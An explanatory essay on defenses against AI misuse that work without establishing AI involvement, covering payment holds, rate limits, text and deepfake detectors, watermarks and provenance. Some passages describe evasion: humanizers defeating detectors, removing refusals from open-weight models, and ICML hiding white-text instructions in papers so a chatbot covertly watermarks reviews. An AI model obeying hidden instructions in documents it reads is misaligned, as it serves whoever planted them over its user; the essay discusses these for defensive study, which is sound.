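# Designing defenses against AI misuse that work without knowing AI was involved

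## What does it mean for a defense not to depend on knowing AI was involved?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as defrauding people, spreading deceptive political content or breaking into computer systems. An attribution-dependent defense acts only after someone has established, or guessed, that AI was involved. Examples include software that flags machine-written text and website checks meant to keep bots out. An attribution-independent defense reaches the same decision whether a human, an AI or some mixture of the two acted. For example, a bank might delay every large payment to a new recipient, or a company might require a second employee to approve each transfer. Many such rules are older than modern AI and were designed to stop human thieves.

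*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a mother who paid $15,000 after hearing a deepfake of her daughter say she was in legal trouble. A skilled human impostor could have made the same call, or a human caller could have read out lines that a chatbot wrote and kept revising as the mother answered. That caller and the chatbot would together be a hybrid actor, meaning a person and an AI system sharing one task. All three versions are authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a scam in which a criminal deceives the victim into sending the money personally.

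Software that detects synthetic speech would, if it worked, stop only the cloned voice. It would miss the mimic and the caller reading the chatbot's lines, because both are speaking in real human voices. But the bank's 24-hour hold on a first payment to an unfamiliar account delays the money in every version, and a rule that makes the bank repay the victim costs the bank the same $15,000 each time.

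"Attribution" can refer to whether AI produced a piece of content or took an action (AI origin), which person or organization is behind it (responsibility), or which model or provider supplied the AI. Police who trace the $15,000 to a gang have established responsibility but may have learned nothing about AI origin. SynthID, a hidden mark that Google embeds in pictures from its Nano Banana image generator, reveals AI origin and the provider but does not identify the person who typed the request. The terms attribution-dependent and attribution-independent refer only to AI origin, so a bank's repayment scheme can be attribution-independent even if the bank wants to know the gang's name.

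### The swap test

A safeguard is attribution-independent if changing the actor, while keeping the action and its effects the same, never changes the safeguard's decision. The action includes its amount, recipient, timing and the credential behind it. In symbols, this means D(a, human) = D(a, AI) = D(a, hybrid) for every action a, where D(a, o) is the decision (allow, delay or refuse) on action a with origin o.

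| Safeguard | What it reacts to | Does the decision change when only the actor changes? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) | Signs that a human is present | Yes |
| Watermark check | A hidden mark that an AI system put in the content | Yes |
| Payment hold | Amount, recipient, account history | No |
| Two-person approval | A second authorized party's consent | No, as far as the requester goes |
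| Speed threshold | Actions per minute | No, though the setting may assume human speed |

The CAPTCHA's entry describes a puzzle that works, because the test applies to what a safeguard does when it functions as designed. An AI that can solve the puzzle gets the same decision as a person, but in that case the CAPTCHA has failed.

Hybrid actors pose a different problem for CAPTCHAs. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe web sessions that shift from human to AI and back, such as when a shopper browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. A CAPTCHA tests the session only once, so the shopper can pass it legitimately before the assistant takes over the purchase.

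Lee and Elmore work at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites and addresses this problem with a product called Precursor. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes a script that collects behavioral signals throughout a visit to tell human traffic from automated or agentic traffic. The rollout to all customers began on 13 July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). In one 24-hour period some weeks later, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites). Lee and Elmore report that behavior often shifts between human and agent within a session, but they give no figure.

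Cloudflare's Precursor is attribution-dependent by design. Yet three months before the launch, the company's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argued that distinguishing bots from humans misleads site owners, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans" and what matters is intent and behavior. The two positions are compatible if site owners treat the score as one clue about abuse. A site that blocks every session with an automated-looking score will also block the shopper's assistant and lose a sale.

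Two-person approval treats human and AI requesters the same. A transfer request needs the same second signature whether it comes from a clerk, the clerk's AI assistant or an intruder with the clerk's password. But if the rule requires the approver to be human, replacing that person with an AI changes the decision. A company that wants a neutral rule has to require two credentials controlled by different parties, rather than two people.

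Suppose a ticket shop sets a speed threshold, blocking any account that makes more than 30 purchase attempts a minute. The rule applies equally to a human and a script, so formally D does not depend on o. But the shop probably chose 30 because nobody clicks that fast. The rule still blocks mostly software, since software takes most of the fast actions. This creates errors in both directions. An attacker whose program makes 29 attempts a minute all night gets through, while a fan who automates a booking for the moment sales open (one of the ordinary users that Cloudflare mentions) may be blocked.

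A better rate limit is based on the harm it is meant to prevent. If a server can handle 100 requests a second and 200 arrive, the operator has to drop some of them, so a limit based on capacity needs no assumption about who is sending them. Rules that look safer can still depend on such an assumption. Two-person approval assumes that the second person has time to read each request. If an AI agent files 500 plausible requests a day, the approver will click "yes" without reading them, while still formally following the rule.

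### Outcomes, steps and structure

Attribution-independent defenses come in a few forms. An outcome-based safeguard is a rule that applies when a particular result occurs, such as a bank's duty to repay a loss. A process-based safeguard requires an action to pass through certain steps, such as a waiting period before the first payment to a new recipient. A structural rule is a process-based safeguard built into a system so that no single actor can skip it. For example, payment software can hold funds until they are approved with a second credential. An instruction in a staff manual to phone a supplier before changing its bank details is only process-based, because a hurried employee, or an AI agent running with that employee's permissions, can ignore it.

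Other writers sort defenses by when they act. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) describes a "Misuse Chain" with a different kind of intervention at each stage: limits on who can obtain a dangerous capability, mitigation of the harm as it happens, and punishment and compensation afterwards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) sorts what society can do once a capability has spread into a similar sequence of avoidance, defence and remedy.

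Not every defense late in the chain is attribution-independent. Anderljung and Hazell's example of mitigation is identifying pornographic deepfakes and keeping them off social media. A platform could do that by scanning for signs of AI generation, but this fails the swap test. Removing any intimate image when the person shown objects would pass.

An AI model's refusals don't fit the scheme well. They don't require anyone to detect AI, because the request has already gone to a model. But they don't affect requests to a human ghostwriter, so they cover only misuse that goes through that model.

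### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relying mainly on attribution-independent defenses can be reconstructed as four premises:

1. Most harm from AI misuse happens through acts outside the model.
2. AI use is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm.
3. Defenders often cannot establish AI origin in time to act on it.
4. Defenders can protect the points where harm happens at an acceptable cost.

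If these claims hold, defenders who wait to find out whether something came from AI will get the answer late, and it would not settle what to do. They could intervene at a better point instead.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated much of this early on in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued against the idea that developers can make a model safe regardless of its surroundings. Rescorla reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 with a more technical argument. He writes that guardrails on hosted models work modestly well, but that a sophisticated user can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and remove its refusals. Since nobody can practically prevent that, he wants defenders to concentrate on the downstream effects.

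Phishing is the standard example of harm that comes from outside the model's output. A phishing email might mention a project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees, and not the text of the email. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They prefer defenses such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work on the link whether a person or a model wrote the email. They extend the point to disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Even if a model writes only true statements, a propagandist can ask it for an accurate news summary and add the misleading frame later.

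Some output, though, is harmful as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is true of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example when a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person shown consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a developer to block all generation of nudity, because this hinders legitimate users far less than refusing to write email would. A reply essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, generalizes the complaint, arguing that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help in deciding which belong where.

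Their biology example is also dated. In 2024 they could argue that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Rescorla cites later evidence that AI models can outperform experts at answering questions about laboratory technique, so AI can now supply part of what made that work hard. He still favors physical controls, such as restricting precursor materials and screening synthesis orders, because refusals can't stop someone running an open-weight model. The premise still holds for most misuse, but not for a narrow class of content whose production is itself the harm.

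AI use is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Con artists emptied bank accounts before voice cloning existed, and Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. But a signal can be useful without being necessary or sufficient, which is why doctors ask about smoking when they assess the risk of lung cancer. Its usefulness to a defender depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common the signal is among harmful cases than among legitimate ones. AI also changes the amount of harm. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person, work that used to take a human some time per victim. AI use therefore isn't proof of wrongdoing, but it could still be a clue, though a weaker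 one as more ordinary customers take up AI assistants.

A good deal of evidence supports sceptics who doubt that defenders can establish AI involvement in time to act on it. Detectors of AI-generated content make many errors, watermarks can be removed, and open models need not add them. When a person and an AI act together, the question may have no clear answer. If a person reads a chatbot's lines on a call, for example, labelling the caller either "human" or "AI" is partly wrong. A bank may also have only minutes to decide on a payment that an investigator could spend weeks reconstructing.

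Still, defenders can sometimes easily learn that AI was involved. Cloudflare names OpenAI, Google and AWS among the companies that cryptographically sign requests from their platforms so that websites can verify the source. Companies that host closed models can also look back over a customer's record. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, since an analyst can weigh hundreds of queries together and may have a finished attack as evidence of intent. But signatures identify only operators who want websites to identify them, and a provider's logs cover only attackers who used that provider, so neither would reveal a thief who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware.

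Rescorla also sees some value in knowing where content came from. He recommends verifiable provenance for authentic content as a defense against disinformation. Provenance can tie a picture to the camera that took it or to an organization that vouches for it. Only the vouching passes the swap test, because a newspaper can sign an AI-made illustration as readily as a photograph, and readers learn who is responsible for it in either case.

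The premise about cost is the weakest of the four. Its proponents Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society." For example, once any video might be synthetic, everyone who relied on realism as evidence of authenticity has to find another way to check. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of these costs because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal way to make developers do so.

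The objection is not decisive, because the alternatives have costs too. Anderljung and Hazell observe that earlier interventions tend to be blunter. For example, a model that will not discuss violence cannot help someone analyze a violent novel. Bernardi and colleagues add that restricting capabilities becomes less feasible as smaller actors become able to train advanced systems. Tests before release are also becoming somewhat less effective. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, attribute this to improvements made after training, through extra computing power at the time of use or software that other people build around a model. They want work on society's defenses to complement controls on models, which they expect to stay relevant.

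The severity of some harms is a harder problem for the cost premise than the expense itself. Anderljung and Hazell agree that policymakers should prefer mitigation and response where possible. They argue that this will not always be enough, and that restricting capabilities makes most sense when the potential harm is very large, other measures do little alone, and the restriction can be narrow. Repayment restores most of what a fraud victim lost, but nobody can repay the victims of a pandemic, so an outcome-based safeguard has little to offer them. Protection against a pandemic therefore depends entirely on blocking the physical steps beforehand.

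Defenders may also not have enough time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer," and wants governments to use it to build defenses. She warns that the buffer may be too short, or the adaptation too hard, to avoid catastrophic attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most and therefore urge quick work on defenses that help whether or not a threat comes from AI. Such a short gap is equally a reason to doubt that the defenses will be ready, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are exposed and that governments have done too little.

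### Societal resilience

Policy writers call the larger goal societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, defines it as a society's ability to resist shocks, absorb them, recover from them and adapt so that the next one does less damage. Its examples for cyberattacks include multi-factor login to keep intruders out, divided networks to contain them, offline backups to restore what they damaged, and incident reporting so that others can learn. All of these pass the swap test, but several of the report's examples for synthetic media fail it, including algorithms that detect and label such media, so a resilience program can include many defenses that depend on knowing AI was involved.

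*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which changes it. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity faces this choice. It can keep the procedure and add software to screen for cloned voices, or it can stop treating a voice as proof. Only the second option removes the need to know whether the caller is a machine.

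Bengio and colleagues judge current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested." They report that incident response for cyberattacks is fairly mature, but detection of AI-generated content is at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI in particular. Much of the dedicated funding is small. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint fund of $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers other causes. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

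Payment holds and offline backups have a track record against human attackers, and the swap test gives some reason to expect similar results against AI attackers. But the test compares identical actions, and AI attackers may act faster, more often, or in ways that no human attacker had the patience to try.

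## How well can anyone tell that AI was involved, and what does the answer reveal?

A defense that depends on identifying AI use is only as good as the test it relies on. Some tests look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, others detect a mark that somebody added on purpose, and website checks analyze how a visitor behaves. Any of these tests can mistake human work for a machine's (a false positive) or miss something a machine made (a false negative). Even a correct result may not help, because many honest people use AI too.

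### Text detectors

The older kind of text detector measures how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the passage and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. The detector combines these into a score called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words) )

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. AI text typically has low perplexity because a model chose likely words when generating it. But clichés and legal boilerplate are predictable too, whoever writes them. Binoculars, a free detector, tries to correct for this by comparing a text's perplexity with how unlikely one model's predictions are according to a second model.

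Most commercial AI-text detectors use classifiers, neural networks trained on large collections of human documents and AI-written counterparts. Pangram's makers also search for human texts that their classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them. Every detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses.

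The best commercial detectors now do well when either a person or a chatbot wrote the whole text. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before ChatGPT, and on 297 passages that leading models wrote from a short prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. No detector missed more than 1% of the AI passages.

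Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested AI detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and their AI-written counterparts. Pangram's error rates were near zero, while RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, did little better than guessing on most of the same material. The Becker Friedman Institute's research brief of the same title (2025) reports that open-source options misclassified up to 78% of human text.

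The choice of detector therefore matters a lot. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a trial in which some detectors cleared every human text and others got every one wrong. The Decoder rightly cautions that a detector that clears all human writing may simply flag very little.

Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be as high as 3/495, or about 0.6%, by a standard rule of thumb. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had over 75,000 peer reviews in 2025, so a false positive rate of just 0.1% could produce 75 wrongful accusations. A rate of 0.6% could produce about 450.

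### Edited and disguised text

Much real writing is partly human and partly machine-made. To study this, Saha and colleagues built a set of 50,156 peer reviews. They started with human reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them, expand their main points or write reviews from scratch. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, did something similar with 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Both groups also used "humanizers," programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors.

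| Material | Tested by | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before ChatGPT | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| AI text from a short prompt | Epoch AI | 100% | 99% |
| AI text imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |
| Human reviews that AI polished | Saha and colleagues | 3% (as "AI") | 3% (as "AI") |
| Human abstracts that AI reworded | Karr and colleagues | 64–80% | 38–49% |
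| AI reviews after a humanizer | Saha and colleagues | 93% (as "AI" or "Mixed") | 87% (as "AI" or "Mixed") |
| AI abstracts after a humanizer | Karr and colleagues | 2–3% | 4% |

The two results for lightly edited human writing probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the content, threw out versions that were too long, and counted only verdicts of "AI," leaving out "Mixed." Karr and colleagues asked for at least some changes and for more human-sounding prose, and applied one cut-off to one score. A detector that detects AI's involvement in the wording of those abstracts is arguably correct. But an editor can't use it to determine whose ideas they contain, which the editor needs to know to apply a rule that permits polishing.

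It can be hard to know whether a detector is wrong when nobody recorded who used AI, as is the case with recent abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15 but 15% of those from 2023–25, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary go with higher scores, so the detector may be reacting to style. But it flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15, which suggests that some of the later authors did use AI.

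The humanizer results are harder to reconcile. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through a product called Undetectable AI, over 96% got past both detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) compared 11 commercial humanizers in *Humanized but Still True?*, and a product also called Undetectable AI was the least successful. On average, seven commercial detectors gave its output only a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the output of WriteHuman, the most successful. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up against another humanizer, StealthGPT. The texts, settings and software versions all differed, so a single detection rate for humanized text would mean very little. An attacker can also try several humanizers against a detector and keep the one that works.

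However, rewriting text to disguise AI involvement often damages its details. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the damage was to quoted phrases, but ten of the tools also altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. These errors matter less to a scammer, who can paste the payment details back in afterwards, than to a student with a bibliography.

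Free detectors did much worse than commercial ones against recent models. Wang and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, another perplexity-based detector, scored 0.37 and 0.39 on rewrites by 2026 models. They more often ranked human text as the more machine-like, even though the prompt had asked for stereotypical AI prose. Jev, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked who had written each text, reached 0.86 even on humanized versions, but at its default setting it also labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

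Text length also limits detection. Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for passages under 50 words, although Pangram did surprisingly well on them. Many scam text messages are under 50 words.

### Deepfake detectors and the human eye

Most detectors for images, audio and video are neural networks trained on labelled examples of real and fake media. They pick up traces left by the generating process. For example, many image generators enlarge a coarse picture in steps, which leaves regular patterns that a program can measure, and a face swap can leave a smear or seam at the edge of the face. Each family of generators leaves different traces, so a detector trained on older families may miss the output of a new one.

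This is why laboratory scores have been a poor guide. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but stayed below human forensic analysts, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Detectors that score 99.6% on an older dataset still drop sharply on the trending deepfakes in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), a benchmark drawn from over 50,000 video clips.

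In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) examined why detectors fail. They used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of a person speaking in public and matched them with 271 real ones. Nine detectors trained on an older face-swap dataset scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator. The retrained detector scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on, and its average across all generators rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Training on a different generator lowered the average to 0.72. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure, but the effect of training on newer clips is unpredictable, and new generators keep appearing.

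Some commercial image detectors are much better than others. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. The strongest, Neural Defend, caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3 of the real images. Three others raised no false alarms but caught only 25–35% of the fakes. The false-alarm figures are rough because the test included only 21 real images. Overall accuracy isn't useful here, because a program that answered "fake" every time would score 79%.

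People do no better on the newest video. Shykula and colleagues showed short muted clips, half of them fake, to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. On the new clips, the volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24% of the real clips for fakes. They caught only 25% of the fakes from one generator, which animates a still frame from a real video, so its output looked about as convincing to them as real footage. The better detectors identified that generator's clips comparatively easily, which means software and people can miss different fakes. The test left out sound and conversation, either of which might help someone who knows the person on screen. Jabarian and Imas mention research in which people experienced with AI spotted machine-written text, but no platform could hire enough of them to read everything.

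### Watermarks and signed records

Detection would be far easier if generators marked their output with a watermark, a hidden pattern such as tiny changes across an image's pixels or a slight bias toward secretly chosen words. A program given the pattern can look for it. A long enough pattern almost never occurs by chance, so finding a watermark can be much stronger evidence of AI origin than a classifier's score.

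ICML, another AI conference, used this idea in 2026, according to Saha and colleagues. The organizers hid instructions in white text in the papers they sent to reviewers. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot, the review it wrote would contain a covert watermark. The organizers could calculate and limit the chance of accusing even one innocent reviewer across the whole conference. The method works because the organizers control the file. It would miss a reviewer who noticed the white text and deleted it.

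Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one, since open models don't have to add one. Rescorla also points to existing techniques for removing SynthID, the watermark in Google's images, and to theoretical reasons to think an unremovable watermark may be impossible, especially when the detection method is public.

Signed content provenance verifies authentic content instead of detecting fakes. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera that follows it signs each picture with a secret cryptographic key stored in the camera. Any later change, even cropping, breaks the signature, so the editing program has to add its own signed entry. The viewer's software can then trace the signed entries back to the camera. A forger gains little by removing this record, because the record is what makes a picture look trustworthy.

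C2PA records are useful only if devices add them, apps and sites preserve them, and browsers or platforms display them. In July 2026, most did not. Rescorla reports that iPhones did not add the records and that, among Google's devices, only the Pixel 10 did. Messaging apps and social media sites often alter the files they carry, which destroys the record. No web browser displayed the records, though LinkedIn and some other platforms did. A missing record is therefore normal and no reason for suspicion. A valid one isn't conclusive either, since an attacker who extracts the key from one camera can sign fakes with it.

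Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as that is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Businesses and other professional users must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers whose systems are already on the market more time to add the marks.

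These duties should make honest AI content easier to recognize. They will do less against fraud, because someone already breaking the law will not worry about a labelling rule. If labels become common, people may trust unlabelled material more than they should.

### CAPTCHAs and bot detection

Websites have to tell whether a person or a program is operating the browser, which is a slightly different question. Even a CAPTCHA that no software can solve can correctly detect a human and still let an attacker's program through, because the attacker can pay people to solve the puzzles and feed their answers to the program.

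Bot-detection services look at behavior instead, such as how the pointer moves, how regular the typing is and which network the visitor comes from. A program can imitate many of these signals, and some people look like bots, for instance because they navigate with a keyboard or use assistive software. Cloudflare's figures for Precursor show how widely such scoring is used, but not how often the scores are right. Proofs of personhood, which try to tie each account to one real person, mainly limit how many accounts somebody can open.

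Bot detection still has good uses. A site flooded with automated requests can slow down any with a high bot score, and a person it misjudges loses only a few seconds. The same score would be a poor reason to close someone's bank account.

### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose that detection worked perfectly. Its value to a fraud team would then depend on the likelihood ratio of AI use between scams and legitimate messages. Bayes' rule gives the effect:

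odds of a scam after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of scam messages and 40% of legitimate ones use AI, and that one message in 1,000 is a scam. If a perfect detector finds that a message used AI, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The finding raises the odds that the message is a scam from 1:999 to 1.5:999, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.15%.

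Now take a behavioral signal, such as a request to pay an account that other customers have recently reported. Suppose it appears in 50% of scams and 1% of legitimate cases. Its likelihood ratio is 50, and it raises the same suspicion to about 4.8%. The difference is easier to see in a million messages, of which 1,000 are scams:

| Signal | Scams flagged | Legitimate messages flagged | Share of flags that are scams |
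|---|---|---|---|
| AI use, perfectly detected | 600 | 399,600 | 0.15% |
| Behavioral signal | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |

The AI detector catches more scams, but only by flagging 40% of all messages. The behavioral signal's flags are also wrong about 95% of the time, so a flag would justify a delay or a phone call rather than a refusal.

Better detectors can't fix this. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI messages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It would flag 56% of the scams and 39% of the legitimate messages, a ratio of 1.44. A perfect detector would raise that ratio only to 1.5, and this maximum falls as more ordinary people use AI to write. Once 60% of legitimate messages involve AI, the same share as scams, the ratio is 1 and detecting AI no longer helps separate the two.

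Evasion can turn a detector's flag into evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose the scammers run their AI messages through a humanizer and honest users don't. If the detector catches only 4% of the humanized messages, about the rate Karr and colleagues measured, it would flag 4.4% of scams and still flag 39% of legitimate messages. Karr and colleagues observed the same reversal with abstracts. Lightly edited ones were more likely to be flagged than full AI drafts that had gone through a humanizer.

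AI origin can still be useful as one clue among several. If it were independent of the behavioral signal, the two together would have a ratio of 75 and raise the suspicion to about 7%. The ratio for AI origin alone can be very high where legitimate use is rare, as with a clone of a particular customer's voice on a call to that customer's bank. The 60% and 40% in the example could also be far from the truth. A fraud team would have to measure the real figures in its own traffic, which would require knowing which past scams involved AI.

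### What victims' reports can show

The best-known official numbers come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first edition to detail losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Of the 1,008,597 complaints the center received, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for about $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

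These shares measure how often complaints mention AI, which can differ from how often crimes used it. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI. A victim who never suspected that a friendly stranger's messages came from a chatbot would not mention AI. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention it, even if people wrote the whole pitch. So the label can miss real cases and include false ones, and the totals don't show which error is larger.

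The breakdown by type of crime suggests that victims are more likely to report AI when its use is visible. AI came up in 6% of complaints about investment fraud, where a victim may have watched a fake video of a celebrity. It came up in only 803 of 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, or 0.4%, and in 135 of 24,768 about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Written messages are among the easiest things to produce with a language model, and recipients have particular difficulty telling that one was used. Phishers may use AI less than investment scammers do, but the numbers would also be low if victims couldn't tell.

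The FBI draws a firmer conclusion than its data allow. It compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and takes the gap to demonstrate that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams had used no AI.

The dollar figures also don't measure how much harm AI added. The average loss in an AI-related investment complaint was about $145,000, against about $118,500 for investment complaints in general. AI might make these scams more effective, but people who lose more might also look harder into what happened and write longer complaints. Even when AI was certainly involved, the AI total includes the full loss, although the criminal might have taken the same money with a human-written script.

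To make a sound estimate, investigators would need to draw a random sample of cases, including ones where the victim noticed nothing unusual, and examine the criminals' side through seized computers or AI companies' records. That could take months per case. The FBI's process for recovering stolen money has to move much faster, and it needs the transaction details from the victim.

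## How do limits on volume work when accounts are cheap?

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, address or credential can take in a given time. It restrains an attack from the start, before anyone has noticed it or asked who is behind it. But the limit usually applies to each account separately, and one criminal can open thousands of accounts.

### The token bucket

Engineers often build rate limits with an algorithm that they call the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens, and each action costs one token. Suppose a messaging service allows 10 messages a day and sets b at 5:

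1. The service adds a token every 2.4 hours, and stops adding them when the bucket holds five.
2. When someone tries to send a message, the service looks for a token in that account's bucket.
3. If it finds one, it removes the token and delivers the message.
4. If the bucket is empty, it refuses the message or holds it until the next token arrives.

The service doesn't need a running clock for every account. It stores the last token count and the time of that count, then works out the current number on demand:

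tokens now = min(b, tokens then + r × time elapsed)

If each account has a bucket that holds up to b actions and refills at rate r, the account can take at most b + r × t actions over any period t. The capacity b allows for honest users, who may send five messages in a row and then nothing until evening. If new accounts start with an empty bucket and r is 10 messages a day, a new account can send at most 30 messages in its first three days.

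A rate limit therefore puts a ceiling on the damage:

harm before discovery ≤ accounts × permitted rate × time to discovery × harm per act

If an attacker has 100 such accounts, the service takes three days to find them, and each message does 20 cents of harm on average, the expected damage is at most $600. Finding the accounts in half the time helps as much as halving the permitted rate, and it doesn't inconvenience honest users. The formula also shows that rate limits are of little use when a single action can do great harm, since a thief who needs only one transfer to empty a company's account will never reach the limit.

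### What an account is worth to an attacker

A Sybil attack evades per-account rules by creating many accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks that guard against hostile computers through redundancy, such as by keeping copies of a file on several machines. The copies offer no protection if one attacker owns all the machines and runs them under different names. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. One assumption is that all participants have similar computing resources, but real attackers can use more computers. If the assumption held, a network could give every member a puzzle at the same moment, each hard enough to occupy a whole computer, and an attacker posing as ten members could solve only one in time.

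If a service can't make extra accounts impossible, it can try to make them unprofitable. An attacker breaks even when an account costs as much as it brings in before the service closes it:

break-even price = permitted rate × time to discovery × success rate × gain per success

Suppose a scammer can send 10 messages a day from each account for three days. If 0.1% of the messages succeed and each success brings in $200, an account earns 10 × 3 × 0.001 × 200 = $6. If accounts cost $5, the scammer makes $1 on each and can profit by buying more, so closing accounts one at a time won't end the attack. If they cost $10, the scammer loses $4 on each.

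Suppose that AI tailors each message to its recipient and raises the success rate to 0.5%. The same account now earns $30, so the $10 account that used to lose $4 makes $20. To restore the old break-even price of $6, the service would have to cut the limit to two messages a day or find the accounts in about 14 hours. Otherwise, it would have to push the price of an account above $30.

Labor costs make the change larger. Before AI, a person could have tailored the messages, but 30 messages at 10 minutes each would have taken five hours. At $5 an hour, that labor would have cost $25, leaving $5 of the $30 to pay for the account. A model that writes each message for a cent leaves $29.70.

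A limit of ten messages a day passes the swap test because it delays the eleventh message whether a person or a program wrote it. But the people who set the limit have to consider what AI makes possible, or they will keep one that made sense only when persuasion was slow and expensive.

### Making accounts or actions cost more

A refundable deposit is the most direct way to raise the price of an account. If a service takes $35 from each new user and keeps the money when it closes an account for fraud, the scammer in the example spends $35 to earn $30. Honest users get their money back. However, some people can't spare $35, users banned by mistake lose their deposit, and a scammer may pay with a stolen card.

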